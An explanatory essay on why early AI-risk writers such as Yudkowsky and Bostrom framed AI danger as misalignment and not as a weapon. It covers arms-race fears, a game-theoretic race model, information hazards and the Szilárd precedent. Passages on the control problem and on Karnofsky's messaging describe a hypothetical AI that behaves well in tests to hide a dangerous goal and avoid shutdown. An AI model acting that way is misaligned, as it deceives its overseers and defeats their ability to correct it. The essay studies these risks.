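# Why early AI-risk advocates avoided describing AI as a weapon

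## Who the early advocates were and what they chose to stress

Between about 2000 and 2015, a small group of writers and researchers warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life. They mainly feared that people would build machines more capable than themselves and lose control of them, and that the machines would pursue goals incompatible with human survival. They wrote much less about governments, terrorists or criminals using such machines against other people. The term "early advocates" covers these writers and the institutes associated with them, chiefly the Singularity Institute in California, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford.

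Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, started the Singularity Institute in July 2000. He had belonged to the extropians mailing list, a 1990s forum for discussing cryonics, nanotechnology and machine minds, and in its first years the institute did little except support his research. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) asked whether a machine mind equal or superior to a human one would turn out "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and described design features meant to make it benevolent. In 2006 the investor Peter Thiel gave the institute $100,000, and it began an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The institute published few peer-reviewed papers in its first decade, and in March 2012 it had more due out that year than it had published from 2001 to 2011.

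The Oxford institute had better credentials but not much more money. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded it in 2005 with a small part of the businessman James Martin's very large gift to the university. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its longest-serving members, the institute at first had only three salaried researchers besides its director. Much of their early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject only around 2010 or 2011, after Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential) and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. The institute closed in April 2024.

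The two groups overlapped considerably. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, and spoke at the accompanying Oxford conference. He also blogged almost daily on Overcoming Bias, which the Oxford institute helped to start in 2006, and those posts became the initial material for the forum LessWrong. As late as March 2012, no other major research institute worked largely on existential risk.

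Few people outside these circles paid attention to AI risk. Yudkowsky (2006) found no major works to cite when he surveyed the literature for his chapter on AI, and he called the group of researchers and donors who dealt with existential risks "presently tiny". GiveWell, a charity evaluator that came to the subject from outside, reported in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* its initial impression that AI risk was getting little attention, and Sandberg remembers sneers. There were exceptions, some of whom mattered later, including Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind, who spoke at the Oxford institute's first conference on AI, in January 2011.

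### Misalignment, misuse and the control problem

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Yudkowsky's best-known early example began with a proposal that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard published in 2001. Hibbard suggested that machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers should then make human happiness the machines' goal. Yudkowsky argued that this training might not produce the intended goal. While such a machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work well. If it later gains the power to rearrange matter, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces, because they satisfy the same detector. Hibbard replied that the analogy did not apply in general to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and by then he had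 replaced the proposal with a more elaborate one. Still, the example shows that the early advocates had in mind harm that could occur even when everyone involved meant well.

Misuse is deliberate. A gang that has an AI system write thousands of convincing letters to defraud pensioners is misusing it, though the system may be doing what its makers and users want. Fixing misalignment would not stop the gang, and might help them by making the system more obedient.

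The control problem is how to make a system that is more capable than humans do what its makers want. The early advocates distrusted testing as a solution because a system could behave well during the tests to protect a dangerous goal. It would have reason to do so if its goal conflicted with human survival and it could work out that its makers would shut it down if they discovered this. Shulman and Armstrong (2011), writing from the Singularity Institute and the drug-discovery company InhibOx respectively, warned that many systems could look benevolent while weak and do great harm once they had improved themselves. Yudkowsky's institute therefore focused on what he called Friendly AI, a system whose benevolent motives stay the same when it rewrites its own code.

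All of this drew on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than humans at all such work could design a still better one. Yudkowsky compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. They steadily added layers of uranium and graphite, but the pile could not sustain a reaction until about the 57th layer, when each fission set off, on average, at least one more. Similarly, if each AI improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 more, the expected total is about 1,670, including the first, and the process then dies out. At 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. Steady work by human researchers could thus carry a system across the threshold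 with little warning.

Not everyone in the group accepted this. Hanson expected a more gradual change. The disagreement matters because a sudden explosion would leave little time to correct a mistake and would give enormous power to whoever was ahead when it began.

### Where the emphasis fell

The Singularity Institute set out its case for newcomers in a short 2010 paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The paper is a good guide to what the institute wanted them to remember. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) headed one section "Indifference, Not Malice" and dismissed the robot rebellion of science fiction. They worried that an AI might have other uses for scarce resources that humans need. It could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own goal and leave too little to keep people alive. They mentioned rivalry between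 developers twice, both times briefly. They said that the competitive advantages of AI would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce, and near the end of a list of useful research they included ways to avoid an "arms race" that the least cautious competitor might win.

In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky similarly started from the observation that few people would knowingly destroy the world, so he found destruction by mistake more troubling. Sandberg writes that the Oxford institute focused mainly on risk from AI systems "with no human maliciousness". He cites a report on malicious uses of AI as the institute's main work on misuse, but that report came out in 2018, after the early advocates had set their priorities.

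The early literature did discuss states, though. Shulman and Armstrong devoted a paper to military competition over AI and put it on a public blog. A year later Muehlhauser, who was then running the Singularity Institute, published a list of strategic questions in *AI risk & opportunity* (2012) that included how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race. This report therefore has to explain a difference of emphasis rather than total silence.

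### Three meanings of "AI as a weapon"

Weapon framing means presenting AI mainly as a source of military or terrorist power for whoever holds it. People who use this framing can mean very different things by it.

They may mean autonomous battlefield systems, such as a drone that selects and attacks targets with little human direction. Shulman and Armstrong set these aside quickly. Drones had taken on a much larger role in war by 2011, but they thought this did not greatly disturb the balance between leading militaries. A country slightly behind in drones can still defend itself or deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

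They may instead mean tools for terrorists or criminals. The fear is that AI gives destructive ability to people who now lack it, for example by guiding a small group with no trained biologists through making a pathogen. This danger grows as more people get access to the technology, so limiting access to a few would reduce the danger.

The remaining possibility is that the first state to build superhuman AI gains a decisive advantage, which depends on an intelligence explosion. In Shulman and Armstrong's scenario, a government runs a secret programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project and has sole access to advanced AI for some months or years. It uses the AI to start an intelligence explosion, which speeds up its research so much that a rival only a few months behind is many generations of technology behind. No single generation has to be decisive, because the leader benefits from all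 of them together, and the gap might become wide enough for it to disarm nuclear-armed rivals safely. Lags of the necessary length have happened before. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and extensive espionage helped the Soviet Union to its 1949 test. Shulman and Armstrong also suggested that a state with such a monopoly might make its rule permanent.

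Whether superhuman AI would confer that kind of power is still disputed. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists reasons for doubt: a nuclear state can keep its command systems off any network, and an attempt to disable its whole arsenal might leave dozens of warheads usable. The choice between the last two meanings is also unsettled in security studies. The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) consider whether AI with general human-level ability would alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread the means of destruction more widely.

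Early advocates worried about how governments might react to talk of AI as a weapon, mainly because AI could give one country a decisive advantage. A defence ministry that believed the first country to build superhuman AI could disarm all the others would have a reason to rush to build it first, whereas news of better drones would probably only lead it to order some. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an online essay from the same circles, considered it unlikely that powerful militaries would leave AI research in private hands indefinitely. Rival countries may cut back on safety or caution because each fears the other will get there first, a pattern known as race dynamics. An accident with a misaligned system could kill people everywhere, even though only the winner would gain the advantage.

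### Possible reasons for the emphasis, and the trouble with motives

The early advocates may have stressed misalignment because they thought it was the larger danger. They may also have feared that describing AI as a weapon would start the race they hoped to prevent. Or they may have followed a norm of discretion about information hazards, Bostrom's 2011 term for risks that come from spreading true information. The last two reasons are forms of reticence, in which a person chooses not to say or stress something because of what listeners might do. One writer could have had all three reasons, and two colleagues who signed the same paper could have had different ones.

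The early advocates' motives are hard to establish, partly because there are few documents. The groups were tiny and did much of their thinking in conversation. Their publications were not meant to record their motives, and outside pressures shaped what they wrote. Sandberg recalls that staff at Oxford felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as normal work, and that they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Because the group had three researchers and that kind of funding, a missing topic is weak evidence that they chose to avoid it.

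Later recollections fill some of the gaps, but hindsight can distort them. Sandberg's history appeared in 2024, when companies and states were already competing openly over AI, and he warns readers that it is neither unbiased nor complete. People looking back know which of their old worries came true, so even their honest accounts can be tidier than their reasoning was at the time. A statement from 2006 and a memory of 2006 should therefore be treated differently, and an inference from what someone left out needs more caution than either.

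Successful reticence is also hard to detect in published work. Suppose that in 2008 one author drafted a page on how a government might use superhuman AI to disarm its rivals, then deleted it after thinking about who might read it, while another author never considered the subject. Their published papers would look the same, and a historian could tell the two cases apart only if the first author had told somebody.

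## The fear that calling AI a weapon would start an arms race

A government that ignores AI does nothing to help solve the control problem, but one that comes to see AI as the decisive weapon might do real harm by rushing to develop it. The argument for expecting this has several steps, and they do not all use the same idea of a weapon.

The feared arms race begins when officials hear that the first country to build superhuman AI could overpower all the others. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. The online essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his 2014 definition, which requires advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Much of the argument depends on officials believing this, since an official who thinks of AI as a better drone or a terrorist's tool can accept being a few months behind.

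The officials then reason that their rivals have heard the same thing. This is alarming only if coming second is a disaster, and even nuclear history is ambiguous about that. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany or Japan had built the first atomic bomb, but it is less clear how much a country lost by being second, third or fourth to build one during the Cold War.

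A government that believed AI could be a decisive weapon would fund its development earlier. Officials might do that for any military use, including drones, though probably on a smaller scale. Once several governments are funding AI, the people running each project have a reason to skip precautions that take time. The prospect of a decisive advantage adds to that pressure, because a country that could safely come second would have time to be careful.

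The fear was that an arms race would produce superhuman AI before anyone had solved the control problem. Any large influx of money, including commercial investment, would have the same effect if it sped up building AI more than it sped up work on controlling it. Early advocates had reason to expect money to have this effect, because very few people worked on the control problem around 2010, and a ministry in a hurry would probably have hired engineers to build AI.

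### Why a race for AI looked worse than the nuclear one

Early advocates asked how well nuclear weapons served as a precedent for AI. Several writers had wanted regulation to slow the development of AI and give people time to make it safe. Some believers in an intelligence explosion answered that countries would compete and regulation would fail, as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, took up this dispute and examined how intelligent software differed from nuclear weapons. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong developed the comparison and found AI worse on most points.

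One difference between nuclear weapons and AI was the value of a small lead. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, but could have kept it only through vast spending and terrible loss of life. A country a few months ahead in an intelligence explosion might keep its monopoly with far less of either. Nuclear latecomers also did fairly well. Deterrence has been stable, and existing nuclear powers protect their allies, so one more country with the bomb is a tolerable threat. A second country with superhuman AI might be too late to deter anyone.

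The other major difference between nuclear weapons and advanced AI was the risk of accidents. A nuclear weapon is dangerous mainly when somebody uses it, whereas advanced AI might kill everyone during development. The Manhattan Project offers only weak guidance on how leaders would act when facing such a risk. Its physicists calculated that a test was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, so leaders never had to choose between giving up a decisive weapon and accepting a serious chance of destroying the world.

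The winner would keep most of the gains while everyone shared the risk, so Shulman and Armstrong saw a collective action problem, in which countries that each act sensibly for themselves produce a result that is bad for all. They also gave reasons why speed and safety might conflict. With more computing power, a project can speed up its research by running its AI systems faster or running many more copies. But people cannot supervise a system in detail if it works much faster than the human mind. Such a system also needs very general rules for making decisions, which make its behaviour harder to predict.

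They added that the governments most optimistic or careless about the risk would tend to take the lead. If ten governments each estimate the danger and their errors differ, the one that underestimates it most has the least reason to slow down. A race would therefore tend to leave the most dangerous decisions to people who had misjudged the risk, even if the average government was well informed.

A treaty restricting AI looked more valuable than a nuclear one, because an intelligence explosion anywhere would threaten every state, either through an accident or through domination by the winner. It also looked harder to achieve. Nuclear inspectors can look for rare radioactive materials and large, specialised plants, but AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout each country. Other states can impose sanctions on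 a country that cheats on a nuclear agreement, but a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become too strong for sanctions to matter. And because AI research could also bring medicines and economic growth, few politicians would restrict it to prevent a remote and unfamiliar danger.

Shulman and Armstrong saw a possible way out. Early AI systems might give some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, and those powers could then enforce safety rules on everybody and proceed slowly. This is not very comforting, because it could happen only after somebody had won the most dangerous part of the race.

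### What cadets and staff at West Point concluded

The philosopher David Chalmers asked members of the military a version of the question. He had begun to think seriously about the intelligence explosion after being invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) considered what might stop such an explosion and judged that the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might choose not to build such machines, or governments might use legal, financial or military means to prevent it.

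Chalmers reported in a footnote that he had discussed the risks of AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the United States Army's academy. Someone asked whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent the creation of human-level or superhuman AI because of these risks. The consensus was that they would not, since prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people recognized the possible consequences. On this reasoning, the American government would see risks in its own superhuman AI but far greater risks in, say, a Chinese one.

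This is weak evidence about governments. It is one informal discussion retold in a footnote, and Chalmers does not say how many people took part or what rank they held. They also predicted only that the government would not forbid the research, which is a weaker claim than that it would fund it. Still, Chalmers published the account within about a year of the conversations, so it is less likely to have been distorted by memory, and the participants were discussing the dangers of an intelligence explosion, not a pitch for a weapon. They accepted that the danger was real and still concluded that their country should not stop the research.

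Avoiding the word "weapon" may not be enough, because an audience trained to think about foreign powers can hear a warning about loss of control and still think of AI as a weapon. They may then conclude that their country should build it first. But if a misaligned system would kill everyone regardless of who built it, the danger of an accident gives no country a reason to build first. To justify building first, they would also have to believe either that their own engineers would be more careful or that the rival would keep control of its AI and use it.

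### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Oxford institute, presents a small mathematical model of the trade of safety for speed. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

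A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, so when µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

The paper calculated the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In its simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The paper described this as close to the real state of AI research, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

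If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 both start with complete precautions, each has an incentive to reduce them. When one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 1 more than losing, so the team gains about 0.01 on average. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its success now has an extra 0.01 chance of becoming a disaster, which reduces the average gain by 0.005. The team is still better off with the lower safety level, and the same calculation applies to the other team.

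As both teams cut further, victory becomes less attractive because it ends in disaster more often. At s = 0.5, another cut of 0.01 still raises the chance of winning by 0.01, but a win is now worth only 0.5. The gain of 0.005 equals the cost, and both teams stop there. The general formula, which applies when µ is smaller than e × n, is

s = µ / (e × n)

and if µ is larger than that, the teams take complete precautions. With the numbers above, s = 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team has improved its position. Each still wins half the time, as it would have done with complete precautions, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

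The paper's formulas also cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everybody's. They give the following chances of disaster:

| Situation | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

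More teams and more enmity between them usually make a disaster more likely, as one would expect. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can also increase the danger, which they called a special case of an information hazard. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, whereas teams that know nothing settle on a moderate level of caution. However, if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because only weak teams gamble and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

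Describing AI as a decisive weapon would plausibly push several of these quantities in the wrong direction. More governments might enter the race, each might come to see a rival's success as a catastrophe, and their intelligence services would start estimating one another's progress. The model supports the claim that racers trade safety for speed. But it assumes that teams are already racing and that the first AI will be transformative, so it cannot show that a race would begin. It also leaves out when governments join, so it cannot show whether early publicity would leave researchers with fewer years to work on the control problem.

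The teams in the model also know the exact probability of disaster at every level of safety and cut their precautions anyway, much as the people at West Point accepted the risk and would have carried on. Better warnings would therefore not help them. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between nations, sharing technology, merging projects, and favouring research in which taking risks gains little. They also noted that teams that hide their capabilities may be safer in the short run but find it harder to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

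### An AI that nobody would need to fight over

Nine years before the race model, Yudkowsky proposed a way to remove the enmity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he suggested that the first superintelligence should act on people's extrapolated wishes instead of its programmers' wishes or a list of moral rules. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes this roughly as doing what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it could, and knew and controlled themselves better. The AI would act on those wishes to the extent that most people shared them.

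One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to give people alive today no motive to fight over how the first AI was set up. If every project would build the same impartial system, it should matter little who finishes first. In the later model, e would then fall to 0, and no team would have any reason to cut its precautions.

People sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI. He first answered that they would probably fail to control it and end up filling the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, which would be just as fatal as filling it with tiny smiling faces. He thought well-meaning researchers with venture capital were much more likely to build one first, and said he would worry about terrorists after he had finished worrying about those researchers.

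Yudkowsky then imagined terrorists clever and cautious enough to solve the technical problem. They know they might be wrong about something important, so they ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would not do it. They need advice that he would accept and that would still correct his errors, so they arrive at something like asking what humanity would want if it knew more. Yudkowsky said he followed the advice he would give to such terrorists.

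The proposal addresses only part of the fear. It leaves out anyone who simply wants to rule the world, and Yudkowsky said he did not know whether the remaining, careful projects would find something to fight over. It also requires rivals to believe a promise they could not easily check. A defence ministry would have to accept that a foreign laboratory's AI would serve both countries' citizens equally, and *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* doubted that the public would tolerate such impartiality in a cold war. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it, partly because it confused a starting point for an AI with a description of a good world to live in.

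Even so, the text shows what concerned him in 2004. He treated conflict over AI as a problem that good design could reduce. He discouraged readers from focusing on terrorists, arguing that accidents by well-meaning researchers were more likely and that debating politics was a satisfying distraction, but he did not mention the risk of governments overhearing.

### Race rhetoric and the competition frame

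The fullest statements of this fear came after the early advocates' period. By 2017 governments were openly announcing ambitions to lead in AI, so the worry shifted from talk starting a race to talk making one worse. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that describing AI development as a race could, like a race itself, encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or increase the risk of conflict. They asked what researchers could do about this and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

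Their concern applied even if AI would not be a decisive weapon. The rhetoric they studied was sometimes military, but it also covered companies and national economies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 slides, *AGI: Racing and cooperating*, listed competitions for researchers, business applications and emerging markets alongside military ones, and noted that competition can drive innovation. Calling all of these races makes it easy to treat a contest for customers as urgently as an arms race, even though a company can make good profits in second place.

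AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, draws a related distinction between incentives that really form a race and people who merely happen to be racing. Imposing large risks on others in order to win, or giving up on coordination on the grounds that the other side will never stop, can be justified only if the incentives are real. If they are not, the belief in a race causes the damage by itself. Two American research centres made similar points about defence policy. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for New American Security, argued that the emerging story of an AI arms race rested on a mistaken view of the risks and added new ones. *Mainframes*, from CSET at Georgetown University, suggested that great powers might neglect investment in safety if they believed they were in an arms race.

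In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, written in the early 2020s for his blog Cold Takes, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave practical advice to people who still wanted to talk about AI risk. In his "caution" frame, the main question is whether everybody will lose by moving too fast, while in the "competition" frame it is whether the right people or the wrong people will build powerful AI first. The two frames often lead to opposite actions. Someone who adopts the caution frame wants to slow investment and improve relations between the major powers, while someone who adopts the other may want to speed up a favoured country or laboratory.

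Karnofsky found merit in both frames but expected people to overrate competition, and he explained how an honest warning could contribute to this. Someone trying to persuade a friend that AI could soon be very powerful, and that building it carelessly would be dangerous, starts with the power because it is easier to understand and the danger makes no sense without it. The friend accepts only that part and rushes to help the right country build AI as fast as possible. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases, which he declined to identify. He worried most about people in and around governments, especially in national security, where he thought officials cared a great deal about staying ahead of other countries and rather little about dangers to the whole world.

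He therefore advised against spreading the message that powerful AI is important and may come soon on its own. He also advised against saying that AI is dangerous without explaining how, or while dwelling on the risks that are easiest to grasp, because "dangerous" also suggests "powerful". He preferred to explain how a misaligned AI could turn against the people who built it, because that gives the builders themselves a reason to go slowly. He also wanted people to understand that an AI system might behave well in tests in order to deceive its makers.

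Karnofsky had applied some of this to his own earlier series of essays on AI. He chose a title about an important century, which he thought would be less exciting to the people he worried about than to the readers he wanted. He raised misalignment before discussing how soon advanced AI might arrive, and he accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them out. He did not claim to have struck the right balance.

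This is direct testimony that a prominent writer on AI risk considered what listeners might do when he chose what to emphasize. But it describes his own conduct in the 2020s and doesn't show that Yudkowsky or Bostrom did the same fifteen years earlier. It is also relevant to the West Point discussion, because Karnofsky was betting that officials who properly understood misalignment would slow down. The people Chalmers met had heard about the danger and would not have stopped, though a conversation with a visiting philosopher probably didn't give them the detailed understanding Karnofsky had in mind.

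### Whether awareness would bring treaties

The fear assumes that officials who grasp what is at stake will compete, but they might negotiate instead. Shulman and Armstrong themselves thought that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, and a government must know about a danger before it can seek an agreement on it. Warning governments early may also help. While superhuman AI is still decades away, a country gives up little by waiting while diplomats talk. A government that first learns of the issue when a rival is close to success is more likely to panic. Early warning would also give negotiators the years they would need to work out what inspectors should look for.

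The history of arms control only modestly supports this hope. The political scientist Ted Greenwood, whom *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes, concluded in 1986 that no agreement had held back a technology that the United States both wanted and was able to pursue at the time. He allowed that the SALT II treaty might have limited the number of separately aimed warheads on existing Soviet missiles. The 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles achieved more, in his view, but it ended one use of a known technology and did not stop a new one from appearing. In 2010 the legal scholar John McGinnis argued that no international institution could verify a ban on AI-driven weapons. The 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND also describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to human-level AI, and proposes as one alternative an "AI cartel" that would separate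 military from civilian applications.

Verification may be easier than it looked in 2011. Karnofsky suggested on Cold Takes that governments could watch for projects that use huge amounts of computing power, as the United States already watches for signs of foreign nuclear programmes. Looking for unusually large concentrations of computers is much easier than following every scientist.

The Cold War gives some reason to doubt that governments would be more careful with a technology that might kill their own people. One might also raise that objection to Greenwood, because most of the weapons in his record threatened the enemy far more than their makers. According to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), dangerous pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, and American and Soviet early-warning systems repeatedly gave false warnings of nuclear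 attack. Both governments accepted the risk of catastrophe for their own citizens because they feared falling behind.

The prospect of treaties is a good argument against complete silence, but a weaker one for describing AI as a weapon. Governments have little reason to negotiate until they understand the shared danger, and officials who hear about a decisive weapon learn mainly what they could gain from it. Someone who feared a race could consistently tell officials a great deal about misalignment while saying very little about using AI to disarm China.

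The race may also have begun already. Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, argued that AI research had long been tied to defence, that military competition was already well under way, and that governments should now manage it. If so, discretion did less to prevent a race than its advocates hoped. But an army can buy AI for many purposes without its government believing that the first superhuman system will decide who rules the world, so the race Geist described could be under way without the one that early advocates feared having started.

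### Two governments or a dozen companies

Even a race between governments might be better than a race between companies. A reader of Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 post asked whether a corporate arms race deserved attention too. If private groups would race anyway, government involvement could reduce the number of competitors. Two governments can sign a treaty and restrain the companies on their own territory, while a dozen companies in several countries may have no way to bind one another.

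The race model partly supports this. When enmity (e) and µ are both 1, and no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and twelve have a 92% chance. But that comparison assumes that companies hate losing as much as hostile states do. A firm that loses to a competitor loses a market, which is far less serious than annihilation. In the formula, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so twelve companies with an enmity of one-sixth are as dangerous as two governments with an enmity of 1, and companies with less enmity than that are safer.

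The model also leaves out the risk of war. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a race between national governments could make conflict between great powers more likely than a race between private firms would. A government that fears permanent defeat might attack a rival's project before it is finished, which a company could not do.

How governments get involved also matters. If each one took over its country's private projects and merged them, there would be fewer teams, and those remaining might eventually agree on limits. If governments instead only funded their own companies and told them to beat the foreigners, there would be as many teams as before, with more hostility between them.

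## The case for discretion about dangerous ideas

The fear of an arms race is a special case of a wider worry that true statements can do harm when certain people hear them. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogued the ways this can happen. He left open how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information, so his paper supplied a vocabulary for discussing discretion without recommending it. Convergence Analysis, a research group that later wrote a guide to the vocabulary, warned against applying it too broadly. An information hazard is only a risk of harm, which may never occur, and applying the label to all biological research would not help.

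### Details, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom called the danger from specific details a data hazard. His examples were the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise without such details. A capable physicist who learns that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and after a successful test, everyone else knows that the attempt is worth making.

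An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something that people already know or could easily find out. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and must discover which ones work best. If a country's experts talk constantly about defending against viruses, an enemy may conclude that viruses deserve more effort than explosives. Bostrom noted that the better a country's defenders focus on its worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. He also thought that clumsy suppression often backfires. Margaret Thatcher's government made *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's rather dull memoir, a bestseller by trying to ban it.

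A template hazard arises when people copy an example. Bostrom's cases include a young person imitating a bad role model and one firm copying another's organisational structure. The Manhattan Project could be an organisational template. Even a warning about a secret government programme to build superhuman AI describes a form of organisation that officials already know how to fund and run.

These types apply differently to three things an AI-risk writer might have published in 2010. One is the sentence "AI could be very powerful." Good's idea of an intelligence explosion was already old by then, and novelists had been writing about powerful machines for even longer, so readers would have learned nothing new from the sentence. It was at most an attention hazard, because it might have led a reader to take an old idea seriously.

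Another is "The first state to build it could disarm its rivals." This was an idea hazard for an official who had never thought about the subject, and would have been an attention hazard for anyone who had read Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 post. It is more dangerous than the general statement about power because it identifies who would benefit and implies that they must build it first.

The last is a usable method of attack, such as working instructions for using an AI system to break into a particular kind of industrial equipment. This is a data hazard, because a reader who wanted to carry out the attack would need no further insight.

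Working instructions and general ideas call for different norms. An author can usually remove working instructions from a paper without weakening its argument, and the few defenders who need them can get them privately. A general idea is much harder to withhold because it is short, other people can think of it independently, and voters and diplomats need it to discuss policy at all. Writers can still choose how often to repeat it, to whom, and how vividly. Early advocates had almost no attack instructions to hide, because the superhuman systems they wrote about did not exist. Any discretion they practised about AI as a weapon therefore concerned general ideas and how much attention to draw to them.

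### Szilárd's secret and Szilárd's warning

The physicist Leó Szilárd tried both secrecy and warning. He left Germany when Hitler came to power, and in September 1933 conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others. He mostly kept the idea to himself for six years. Early in 1939, after German chemists discovered uranium fission, he asked other physicists not to publish their findings on the neutrons it released. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Within days of the group's April 1939 paper, German physicists were writing to their government about nuclear explosives.

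In August 1939 Szilárd helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and hinted that Germany was already interested. Szilárd had spent years hiding the idea from governments, but he now shared it with the United States because he thought Germany already had it. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who turned against nuclear weapons, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* that Szilárd believed he was racing Hitler.

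The belief was partly mistaken. Germany had a uranium project in 1939, and some of the world's best physicists worked on it. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort, which would have taken years and used scarce materials and workers. The Manhattan Project was just getting under way, and for the rest of the war it had no serious German competitor. The United States used the bomb against Japan three months after Germany surrendered. In those three months, Szilárd organised a petition, signed by 70 scientists, to restrain the bomb's use.

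The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had a similar experience. In 1939 he realised that fission could produce an explosion of unprecedented power and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, for the same reason as Szilárd, and confided in colleagues. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

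People who favour discretion can draw a strong lesson from this. Two scientists who dreaded the weapon helped to create it by warning about it, and their warning was based on a guess about a rival. An early advocate who told Washington in 2005 that another country might build superhuman AI first would have had even less evidence, since no government was known to be trying.

The history also shows how little secrecy could do. Szilárd's appeal failed as soon as one laboratory refused it. American physicists did eventually stop publishing on fission, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on the subject had disappeared from Western journals, inferred that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin. Szilárd also could not have known in 1939 what Germany would decide in 1942. If it had decided otherwise, his earlier silence would look like the mistake. His letter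 may also have mattered less than its fame suggests, because serious American funding began only after October 1941, by which time British scientists had reported that a bomb was feasible.

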